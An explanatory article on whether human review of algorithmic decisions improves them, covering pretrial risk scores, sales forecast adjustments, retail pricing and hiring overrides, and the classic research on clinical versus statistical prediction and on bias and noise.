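# Whether human review improves algorithmic decisions

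## What human review of an algorithmic decision is

In human review of an algorithmic decision, a person with the power to change the outcome examines a computer system's output, either before it takes effect or later, on appeal. The system supplies a score, a recommendation or a draft decision, and a judge, caseworker, doctor or loan officer confirms or changes it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and manuals that call for human review in the public sector, and noted that policymakers rarely cite evidence that it works. People disagree about whether it does, partly because they use the same term for different things.

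Bail decisions illustrate the parts of human review. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home before trial and on what conditions. Dozens of American jurisdictions give that judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that uses nine facts about age, charge and criminal record to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. A sample report from the Montana Court Administrator's Office, *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026), concerns an invented defendant, born in 1984 and arrested on 8 April 2026 for trespass and theft. The defendant has a prior misdemeanor conviction but no felony conviction, has served a sentence of incarceration, and has no missed court dates, pending charges or violent offences.

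The assessment adds up points and converts each total to a score, using tables that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research published in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A prior conviction adds one point to the total for missed court dates, and one point converts to a score of 2 on a scale of 1 to 6. For a new arrest, the misdemeanor adds one point and the past sentence adds two, and three points convert to a score of 3. The violence total is one point, below the four that raise a flag. In Montana's records, 90 percent of people who score 2 for missed court dates come to court, and 75 percent of people who score 3 for a new arrest stay free of arrest.

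The next step is to set the threshold. Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) is a grid with one score along each side and a release level in each box. Scores of 2 and 3 lead to Level 1, which means court reminders and basic conditions such as staying in the state. If the same defendant had also had a pending charge, the scores would have been 3 and 4, which lead to Level 2, with a monthly check-in. A state advisory committee chose where Level 1 ends, based partly on how much supervision Montana can afford, because no statistic determines that cutoff.

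The judge decides last and may depart from the grid because of circumstances in the case. This is an override, a reviewer's decision that differs from what the system recommended. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of someone who faces a first-degree violent charge but scores very low because they have no record. The guide discourages the word "recommendation" and describes the grid as a "starting point for judicial decisions". The Montana Court Administrator's Office does use the word, but adds that the recommendation in no way limits the judge. Under either description, the grid sets a default that the judge can depart from.

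A risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, and the grid treats that prediction as a reason to intervene. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a defendant's risk is a different matter from whether intervening would help. Some defendants would stay out of trouble under any decision, and some would reoffend under any decision. Cash bail would prevent a crime by some of the others and provoke one by the rest. Two people with the same score can belong to different groups, so a reviewer who departs from the grid may accept the prediction and doubt only that cash bail will help.

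### Four arrangements

Montana's judges work under what one can call *advice*, where the system advises and a person decides every case. What that person knows varies a great deal. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge held a hearing, had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from the defence about the arrested person's job, family and years in the area. In a similar trial in four Utah counties, the judge held no hearing and worked from an electronic file containing the charges, an officer's sworn account of a paragraph or two, and whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up. Both count as a judge with a risk score, but the Utah judge had much less information to add to it.

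Under *checking*, the system produces a result that is ready to use, such as a draft refusal of a benefit or a facial-recognition match, and a person must approve each one before anyone acts on it. The reviewer starts from a finished answer, so agreeing takes the least work. For this reason, European data-protection regulators have insisted that human involvement be more than a "token gesture".

Under *referral*, the system decides most cases itself and passes the rest to a person. A lender might approve every application above one score, refuse every application below another, and send those in between to an underwriter. The underwriter can correct mistakes only in this middle band, because nobody reviews the applications that the system scores above or below it.

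Under *appeal*, the decision takes effect first and a person examines it only if someone complains. Green objects that this puts the burden on individuals after they have been harmed, and that many of them have neither the means nor the knowledge to appeal. The people who complain are not a random sample, and they often bring facts that the system never had.

Cases that the lender's system never refers and decisions that nobody appeals are solely automated, meaning that they are decided with no meaningful human involvement. European data-protection law restricts such decisions. Evidence about one arrangement generalizes poorly to another, and most of the good evidence is about algorithms that advise a human decision-maker.

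### What the two sides disagree about

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the system's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and past convictions. U is the reviewer's private information, meaning facts that bear on the outcome and that the reviewer can see but the system cannot. ε stands for noticeable cues that have little bearing on the outcome, along with influences such as fatigue.

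Defenders of review on grounds of accuracy say that the system supplies a sound initial basis, f(X), and that the person enriches it with U. Their opponents say that what the person adds is mostly ε, so that review replaces a steady judgement with a subjective and inconsistent one. Both could accept the notation. They differ over how much U there is, and over whether people can tell it from ε while they are deciding. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's own examples show the difficulty, since they file a defendant's expressions of remorse under U and demeanour under ε, and a judge reads both from the same face. (A third group defends review for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, chiefly that people deserve a hearing.)

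Human decisions can contain two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, as when a judge sets conditions that are too strict for nearly everyone. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, either by different judges or by one judge on different days. A fixed formula has no noise, because the same nine facts always give the same scores, but it may well have bias. In court records, a well-founded override and a noisy one look alike, because in both cases two defendants with identical scores are released on different terms.

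Critics of human judgement often call it "arbitrary", and critics of algorithms use the same word, which has at least three meanings. An arbitrary decision may be inconsistent with the decisions in like cases, which is close to noise. It may depend on irrelevant factors. Or nobody may be able to give reasons that support it. A decision can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not in another. A judge who treats every defendant with a tattoo harshly is consistent, but still arbitrary if tattoos have no bearing on risk. A judge with a sound hunch may reach the right result and have no reasons to offer.

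Formulas are consistent, but they can still be arbitrary. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, cite an earlier study which found that in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, the PSA's age factors had virtually no correlation with the outcomes they are meant to predict. Yet every 22-year-old assessed there gets two extra points towards the new-arrest score because of their age. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrariness is not usually a moral problem in itself, but becomes one in special circumstances, such as when many institutions use the same algorithm and it arbitrarily excludes the same person from all of them.

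### Three comparisons

Researchers can measure how well a person decides alone, how well the system's outputs would do alone, and how well the person decides with the system. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) call these human-alone, AI-alone and human-with-AI in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Comparing each pair answers a different question, and the answers are easy to confuse.

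In an invented example, a caseworker alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, the system alone gets 80, and the caseworker using the system gets 75. An agency that compares its results before and after buying the system will accurately report five more correct decisions. The system's advice helped the caseworker, but the caseworker's review did harm, because the agency would have got 80 cases right by leaving the system's outputs alone. Only a comparison between the caseworker using the system and the system alone tests whether review adds value.

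When the decision is a yes or a no, that comparison is a matter of counting, because the two differ only in the cases where the reviewer overrides. The value of review for accuracy is the number of overrides that correct an error minus the number that introduce one. If the caseworker overrode 15 outputs, correcting 5 errors and introducing 10, the number of correct decisions would fall from 80 to 75. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether review helps. Complementarity is a stricter standard that requires the person and the system together to be more accurate than either alone, which here means at least 81 correct decisions.

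The Dane County trial compared the judge's decisions with and without the system. The judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation in cases whose number ended in an even digit, but not in the others. The trial had no group in which the system decided alone, so researchers have to reconstruct one from incomplete records.

### The selective labels problem

A court can learn whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them. If the system recommends release but the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out which decision was right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the general case, in which the decisions being evaluated determine which outcomes evaluators can observe. Lenders have the same problem because they can't learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

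One way to estimate the failure rate of detained defendants is to use the rate for released defendants with the same score. This works if judges detain on the recorded facts or on noise, but not if they detain on private information. Suppose that, among people with a score of 4, the judge detains those who have threatened a witness, a fact missing from the records. The detained are then more dangerous than the released, and the estimate makes the system's plan to release them look safer than it is. The method is therefore valid only if judges have no useful private information, and whether they do is the question under study.

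The problem also affects ordinary validation studies. Severson and colleagues examined 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found that court appearance fell from 90 percent in the lowest risk class to 48.5 percent in the highest. They had to leave out defendants who stayed in custody throughout, so the rates cover only people judges were willing to release. This can distort the results in either direction. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that such figures may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

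Random assignment partly solves this problem. Since the case number alone determined which Dane County cases came with a printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would reoffend on release. If judges with the printout release three fewer such people per hundred cases, they must have denied release to three more, and nobody needs to identify them. The same reasoning applies to people who would not reoffend. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore calculate the difference in error rates between judges with and without the advice, although neither error rate can be known.

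They can generally give only a range for the system alone, because some of its recommendations cannot be checked. In their interim data, the judge who had the printout departed from it in 232 of 948 cases. In 162 of these, the printout recommended cash bail and the judge asked only for a signed promise to return, so the outcome is on record. In the other 70, the printout recommended a signature and the judge demanded cash. It is unknown what those people would have done on a signature alone, so these overrides mostly cannot be judged right or wrong.

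### What "better" may mean

All of this takes accuracy as the goal, but an accurate rule can be useless. If fewer than 5 percent of arrested people reoffend, a rule that predicts nobody will is right more than 95 percent of the time. Someone has to decide how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime, which is a value judgement. Reviewers may also have aims beyond prediction. A sentencing judge considers just punishment and deterrence, so a sentence that departs from the risk score isn't necessarily a mistake about risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

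Making decisions fairer can make them less accurate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) showed in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that the best algorithm for pretrial release uses one risk threshold for everyone when it has no fairness constraint, but has to use a different threshold for each race under several definitions of fairness. A reviewer who narrows a racial gap may lose some accuracy and still be doing what the agency wants.

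The formula is more consistent almost by definition, since every override treats two people with the same scores differently. Accountability requires a person who can give reasons for the decision and answer for it, which a rearrest rate does not measure. Having a reviewer does not guarantee accountability either. Green argues that agencies and vendors can use the reviewer to shift responsibility for a bad algorithm onto the front-line worker who signed off on the decision.

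## The case that a person enriches what the system supplies

The most common argument for human review is that the reviewer knows things the system doesn't. It has four premises. The system uses only data that have been recorded and fed into it. Those data omit some facts that bear on the outcome. The reviewer notices at least some of the missing facts. The reviewer also weighs them well enough to make the final result more accurate than the system's own. Few people would dispute the first two premises. The dispute is mostly over noticing and weighing, because a reviewer can know something relevant and still make the result worse by giving it too much weight.

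### What a reviewer may know

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in the 1950s that formulas predict human behaviour at least as well as clinicians do, but he also gave the standard example of when a person should overrule a formula. A formula uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to estimate a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because too few people in its data had one to estimate the effect. A person would know to lower the estimate without such data, because a broken leg makes going out difficult.

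Most facts that reviewers bring up are less decisive than the professor's broken leg, which nobody doubts and whose effect is large enough to outweigh everything else. A judge may hear that a defendant has found a job, but the job may not last, and its effect on reoffending may be small. The formula may also already capture some of that effect through age and criminal record, in which case a judge who adjusts for the job counts it twice.

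Some evidence suggests that experts who beat a formula do so because they have extra information, not because they judge the same information better. The psychologist William Grove and his team collected 136 studies that compared experts with formulas, and the experts were clearly better in only 6 percent of them, or about eight. According to a summary of that review quoted in Collins (2018), *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, the experts had more data than the formula in almost all of those studies.

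A reviewer can also catch errors in the recorded data. Suppose a clerk had wrongly entered a pending charge for the Montana defendant in the previous section, which would have added a monthly check-in. A judge who learns from the defence lawyer that a court dismissed the charge can correct the record. This may be the safest contribution a reviewer makes, because the judge only corrects a fact and leaves the prediction to the formula. Reviewers may also notice errors in the score itself. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a child-welfare hotline whose staff followed the score less often when it misestimated risk, although overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

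In business, a reviewer's private information is often about recent changes. Software that extrapolates last year's sales can't allow for a price cut that the marketing department agreed on yesterday, but a reviewer who knows about the cut can. The reviewer loses this advantage if the firm starts entering its promotions in the software.

A reviewer may also be able to tell who would benefit from help, which a risk score does not measure. This matters when help is scarce, because policies often give it to the most vulnerable people first, whether or not they would gain the most. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this for homelessness services. Two households need one place in transitional housing, and the standing rule gives it to the worse-off one. Each household's gain from the place is a random draw unrelated to how badly off it is, so the better-off household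 would gain more half the time. With four households, the worst-off one would gain the most only one time in four. Whenever another household would gain more, a caseworker who overrides the rule to give it the place raises total welfare.

The real gap is probably smaller, since need and benefit are likely to be somewhat correlated (a bed does more for someone sleeping outdoors than for someone on a friend's sofa). The model also assumes that the caseworker can tell exactly how much each household would gain, which takes for granted the two premises in dispute. Pokharel and colleagues also looked at records from St. Louis. Caseworkers there shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had just come free, and they overrode most on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. That may be sensible rationing, or it may reflect staffing and intake schedules. The pattern doesn't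 show whether the households did better.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

Sales forecasting at firms that sell physical goods is the most literal test of the argument. Software forecasts how many units of each product will sell, and an employee changes the number or leaves it alone. A few weeks later the firm learns the true figure, whichever forecast it used, so the selective labels problem hardly arises.

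Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Each record included the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales. The software extrapolated from past sales, and staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then reviewed its forecasts using promotion plans, weather forecasts and news about customers. The three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts, while the retailer, which had far more to review, changed between 8 and 14 percent.

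The table gives the error before and after staff adjusted a forecast. Error is the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. The means exclude the most extreme 2 percent of values.

| Adjustment | Forecasts | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
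| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward adjustments helped in both groups. Upward adjustments doubled the retailer's error. At the manufacturers, they slightly improved the typical forecast but made a minority of forecasts so much worse that they raised the average error. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the manufacturers' net gain from both kinds of adjustment at 3.6 percentage points. That is a modest return on the effort, given that the drug company alone held 17 review meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time.

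The size of a change mattered as well as its direction. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74 percent of the larger half moved the forecast the right way, against 55 percent of the smaller half, which is little better than chance. For downward changes, the figures were 79 and 63 percent. Fildes and Goodwin argue that people make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Many small changes seemed to serve no purpose except to show that the forecaster was doing the job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the products that come up early, then tire and let more of the later forecasts pass unchanged.

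More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. If the problem were timing, such as a promotion whose effect arrived a month late, the next month's adjustment should usually have been right. Fildes and colleagues found that 43 percent of the upward adjustments that followed a wrong one were also wrong. They attributed the errors to optimism, which Fildes and Goodwin think forecasters partly pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing. If so, the staff knew about a real event but expected too much of it.

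The success of downward adjustments may not all come from private information either. At the retailer, repeating last week's sales figure gave a smaller mean error than either the software's forecasts or the staff's adjusted ones, so the staff may only have been correcting for a poor formula. The manufacturers are better evidence for the enrichment argument, because their downward adjustments brought the mean error to 26.6 percent, compared with 41.4 percent for repeating last month's figure.

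The research group's later work is less encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustment improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. As before, downward changes did well, particularly large ones, and upward changes were more likely to do harm. The paper found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They appeared to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value, which in the notation of the previous section means they were adding more ε than U. This counts heavily against the premise that reviewers notice the right facts, because the forecasters had every opportunity to know things that the software didn't.

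### When the reviewer has a different aim

The retailer's upward adjustments look terrible as predictions, but the staff often had a legitimate aim other than predicting sales. They wanted to know how much stock would be enough in all but the most extreme weeks. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550. An accuracy test counts the extra 50 as an error when it may be a sensible precaution. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the practice, because the staff had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable or checked whether their adjustments left the shops with too much stock. Without those checks, nobody could say how well the adjustments served their purpose.

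A study of supermarkets offers firmer support. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) analysed orders, deliveries and till records for 19,417 combinations of item and store, across five stores of one chain. An automated system advised each manager what to order and when, to keep costs down. The managers consistently changed the advice by moving orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. How much they did so varied with such things as a product's shelf space and case size, which a manager who has to get the goods onto the shelves would consider. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers improved on the system by taking account of two factors that it ignored. Because the managers' changes were so regular, a programmer could presumably build much of this knowledge into the system.

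Profit is a fairer test than forecast accuracy when staff have several aims at once. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment that measured profit at a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool listed products to withdraw from particular stores, and the merchants, who manage the product range, could keep any of them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer randomly chose 15 percent of the stores to follow the tool and let the merchants decide in the rest. Compared with the tool alone, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

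Merchants raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones, so the average combined gains and losses. One plausible reason is that a newer product has too short a sales history for the tool to judge, while the merchant has some idea why customers are buying it. An old product has a long record, so the merchant probably has little to add beyond an opinion or perhaps an attachment to the product.

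A later experiment at a chain in the same trade had the opposite result overall. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, compared products managed by automation alone with products whose sales forecasts the merchants could change. The changes raised profitability by 4.92 percent. The merchants changed an input, and the algorithm then worked out how much stock to hold, whereas in the earlier experiment merchants had reversed the tool's final recommendation. This may be why the results differ, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

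In their *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele break the gain down by type of product, for 17,476 products and 24 merchants. On growing products, the merchants cut the mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, from 5.98 to 2.35. On established products, it fell only from 2.26 to 2.25. The tenth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 66 percent of the profit gain and the top fifth for 97 percent, while the merchants' changes lowered profit on some low-margin products.

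The merchants changed the forecast for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low, even though they had little to add on some of them. They seem to have taken more care where more money was at stake. The same people, with the same access to suppliers and customers, weighed their knowledge well in one part of the range and poorly in another.

### Prices at an online retailer

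Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has run the biggest test of this kind. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that discount with a larger one. They follow shifts in fashion that are hard to turn into data, so in theory they are the kind of reviewers the enrichment argument describes.

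In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in which a company blocked managers' changes to an algorithm's prices for randomly selected groups of products. Managers in the first experiment did not know about the blocking, so they couldn't change their behaviour in response. As a precaution, that experiment covered only the half of overrides that looked worst in advance, based on forecast profit margins under the manager's price and the algorithm's. Blocking those overrides raised prices by 30 percent, cut sales by 65 percent and increased profit by 237 percent.

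The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override for 13 days. On the products that managers had wanted to change, prices rose by about 14 percent and revenue fell by 38 percent, with no significant effect on profit. The researchers then used the same forecast to split these overrides into a better and a worse half. Blocking the better half lowered profits, so those overrides had been worth making. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise profits, but the effect was not statistically significant.

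The managers' main weakness was that they set one discount for all countries, whereas the algorithm priced each country separately. A manager may correctly judge that a boot is going out of fashion in one market but then cut its price in all of them. This mistake is hard to avoid with so many products and markets.

The better overrides are also weaker evidence of private information than they first appear. If the company's own software could identify them in advance, the managers did not need any information that the software lacked. Huelden and colleagues suggest that a good override may work because the manager is allowed to make a change that the algorithm cannot. The company sets safety limits on the algorithm, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, and a manager's override can exceed them.

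### Decisions about people

In decisions about people, the reviewer often has far more information than the system. Lee and colleagues studied a selective American university where admissions officers read essays and recommendation letters as well as grades. Alongside each application, the officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from a model of past admissions decisions. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, and for each of 19,545 applications they chose at random which model's score to display. Seeing a higher score made no meaningful difference to whether the officers admitted an applicant, even where the models disagreed widely.

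These officers clearly weren't copying the score, but they came so close to ignoring it that they can hardly have been enriching what the system supplied. The experiment can't show whether their decisions were better than the model's, because a university choosing a class has several aims and no agreed right answer for each applicant.

Student advising gives a clearer sign that staff act on facts outside the data. Lee and colleagues summarise a randomised trial by Schechtman and colleagues at Georgia State University, where advisers worked with an algorithm. Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly aimed using context the algorithm did not have. This supports the premise that reviewers notice unrecorded facts. It is weaker evidence that they weigh those facts well, since an adviser may learn of a student's money troubles and still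 choose the wrong remedy. The trial also found that an adviser's style affected how students fared, which suggests that how much a person adds depends a good deal on who that person is.

The evidence from hiring goes against human review. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged but did not require managers to use the ratings. The data cover about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires after testing began, under 445 managers. The ratings helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds, which are meaningful differences in a job that the median worker leaves after 99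 days.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. They reasoned that if managers make exceptions only when they learn something in an interview that the test missed, managers who make more exceptions should end up with better workers. Instead, even after the researchers allowed for the ratings in each pool of applicants, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. These managers did not seem to be trading a shorter stay for faster work, because in the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions were not linked to higher output.

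The researchers concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they have extra information. This weakens the premise that reviewers weigh their private information well, but does not settle whether they have any. The evidence is also limited because the researchers had no record of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had passed them over. Nor did the researchers randomly assign how much discretion managers used, so those who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways, such as by recruiting where green applicants were unusually weak.

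## The case that human judgement is too arbitrary to add anything

The hiring managers whose exceptions led to worse hires fit an argument that psychologists have been making since 1954. That year, Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies that compared the predictions of trained people with those of formulas, and found that the formulas did better. Two psychologists at the University of Oregon later worked out much of the explanation, and Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein brought the argument to a general audience in *Noise* (2021).

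According to this argument, human review tends to replace a steady prediction with a worse one. People weigh the same facts differently from one occasion to the next, and much of the extra information they use has little to do with the outcome. They also depart from good rules too often, because each departure seems justified at the time. Human judgement is "arbitrary" here in two senses, because it is inconsistent between similar cases and driven by irrelevant factors. This can happen even when the reviewer is neither lazy nor prejudiced.

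Those who hold this view differ in how far they take it. Bishop and Trout claim that experts would sometimes do better to accept the answer a clever eight-year-old could calculate from a formula. Meehl joked in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* that the studies almost seemed to imply that psychologists should avoid talking to a patient or thinking about him, but he warned statisticians not to conclude that clinicians add nothing.

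### Choosing facts and combining them

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. It cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. All the patients later died. The overall ratings did not predict how long they lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

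People find it hard to combine facts measured on different scales. Suppose one applicant to a graduate school has an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most people would let a strength in one make up for a weakness in the other, but few know how much of a difference in grades 70 test points should offset. A formula can use weights estimated from past students and apply them equally to every applicant.

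### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from a technique psychologists called bootstrapping. A researcher asks a judge to rate many cases, fits a formula that predicts the ratings from the recorded facts, and then uses the formula in place of the judge. Because the formula is fitted only to the judge's ratings and not to the true outcomes, one might expect it to be less accurate than the judge.

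Goldberg (1970), *Man Versus Model of Man*, set out the conditions under which a model of a person's judgements predicts better than the person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to predict whether each of 861 psychiatric patients would eventually be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. For 26 of the psychologists, the model of their judgements was more accurate than they were.

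A formula fitted to a judge's ratings can predict outcomes better than the judge does, because it keeps the judge's general policy and drops the variation around it. The judge's rating can be written as J = M + e, where M is the formula's value and e is the remainder. If e is unrelated to the outcome, the judge's correlation with the outcome equals the formula's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the correlation between J and M. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) If the formula correlates 0.40 with the outcome and 0.80 with the judge, the judge correlates only 0.32 with the outcome.

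If a judge used information that the formula lacked, its effect would also be in e, the part of the judgement that the formula does not reproduce. Comparing the judge with the formula therefore tests whether the judge's departures from their usual policy contain more information than noise. In Goldberg's study the departures could hardly have contained much information, since the psychologists saw only the 11 scores that the formula used.

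Bail judges see far more than the recorded data, so a similar result for them is stronger evidence against review. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a model to predict judges' release decisions and found that following it would have reduced crime more than the judges did. What the judges saw in court seems to have hurt their predictions more than it helped. The finding is an average, so some judges may have used what they saw well.

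In one well-known exception, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74 percent of the time, against 72 percent for models of their judgements. But some of the ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, the models beat 72 percent of the officers. Dawes added that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

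### Why crude formulas do well

One explanation for bootstrapping is that the model distils the judge's expertise. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by building formulas with weights of random size. They kept only the direction in which each fact counted, so a higher grade always helped an applicant. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome in four of their comparisons.

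| Prediction | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by 80 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

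Random weights did about as well as the weights inferred from the judges, or better. So the judges' sense of how much each fact matters added little, though they did know which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

Formulas with equal weights beat the people every time, and in three rows they also beat regression, which estimates the best weights from data. To build one, a researcher converts each fact to a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, makes sure that higher always means better, and adds the results. Without a common scale, the sum would be meaningless because test scores run into the hundreds while grades only go up to four.

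Equal weights work for two reasons. First, moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking of cases, as long as no weight changes sign. If X and Y are unrelated facts with equal spread, the results of X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Second, estimated weights partly reflect chance features of the sample. Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 or 20 past cases for each fact before it reliably beats equal weights.

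The admissions committee's figure of 0.19 is imprecise because it comes from only 23 students. The committee had admitted all of them, which narrows the range of its ratings and probably lowers the correlation. The other rows don't have this problem.

People still have to choose the facts. In the 1970s, when the Denver police wanted a new bullet, the two sides in the dispute argued over particular bullets. Researchers instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those aims, and gave the aims equal weight. This identified a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. People set the aims and rated the bullets before the formula combined the ratings. In human review, a person has to combine unlike things after the formula has already done so.

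### Why people depart from good rules

Some universities in the 1970s used a formula to screen applicants and then let staff choose among those above a cutoff. Dawes thought people keep this last step because they remember the exceptions. Someone who knew a student with a mediocre test score and a brilliant career will recall that student in the next admissions meeting, but not the many others with mediocre scores who had ordinary results.

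Reviewers also get misleading feedback. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it carelessly and get the small tip he predicted. An admissions officer who takes a chance on an applicant sees that student do well, partly because the programme is good, and never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

People also want the future to be more predictable than it is. A dean told Dawes that a formula with a correlation of about 0.4 was hardly better than a committee with 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". The formula accounts for 16 percent of the variation in outcomes (the square of its correlation) and the committee for 4 percent. The dean took the other 84 percent as a sign that a better method must exist, but most of it may be unforeseeable luck.

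Dawes also had a moral objection to exceptions. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it must turn away someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. This is a good argument against casual exceptions, but it has less force where the reviewer looks at everyone equally closely, or where places are not limited, as when a judge decides on bail.

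### Bias squared plus noise squared

*Noise* turned these findings into a general account of error. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgements to shots at a target. A biased team's shots cluster to one side of the bullseye, and a noisy team's shots scatter around it. Statisticians measure the total with the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses. It divides exactly into two parts:

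mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each miss equals the average miss, called the bias, plus a remainder. The remainders average zero, so the terms that multiply bias by remainder cancel when one averages the squared misses. Noise is the standard deviation of the remainders, which measures their typical size.

Suppose five insurance staff estimate the cost of the same claim at 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 thousand dollars, and it turns out to cost 100. Their errors are −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, which average 10, so the bias is 10. The squared errors average 300, of which bias contributes 10² = 100 and noise, the variation among the estimates, contributes 200. A formula that always gives 110 has the same bias and no noise, so its squared error is 100. A formula that always gives 115 is more biased than the staff but still beats them, with a squared error of 225. One that always gives 120 has a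 squared error of 400 and does worse than the staff.

A rule that is consistently wrong can beat a group of five that includes someone who is exactly right, because nobody knows in advance which of the five to listen to. Squaring the errors also matters, because it makes one miss of 30 count as much as nine misses of 10.

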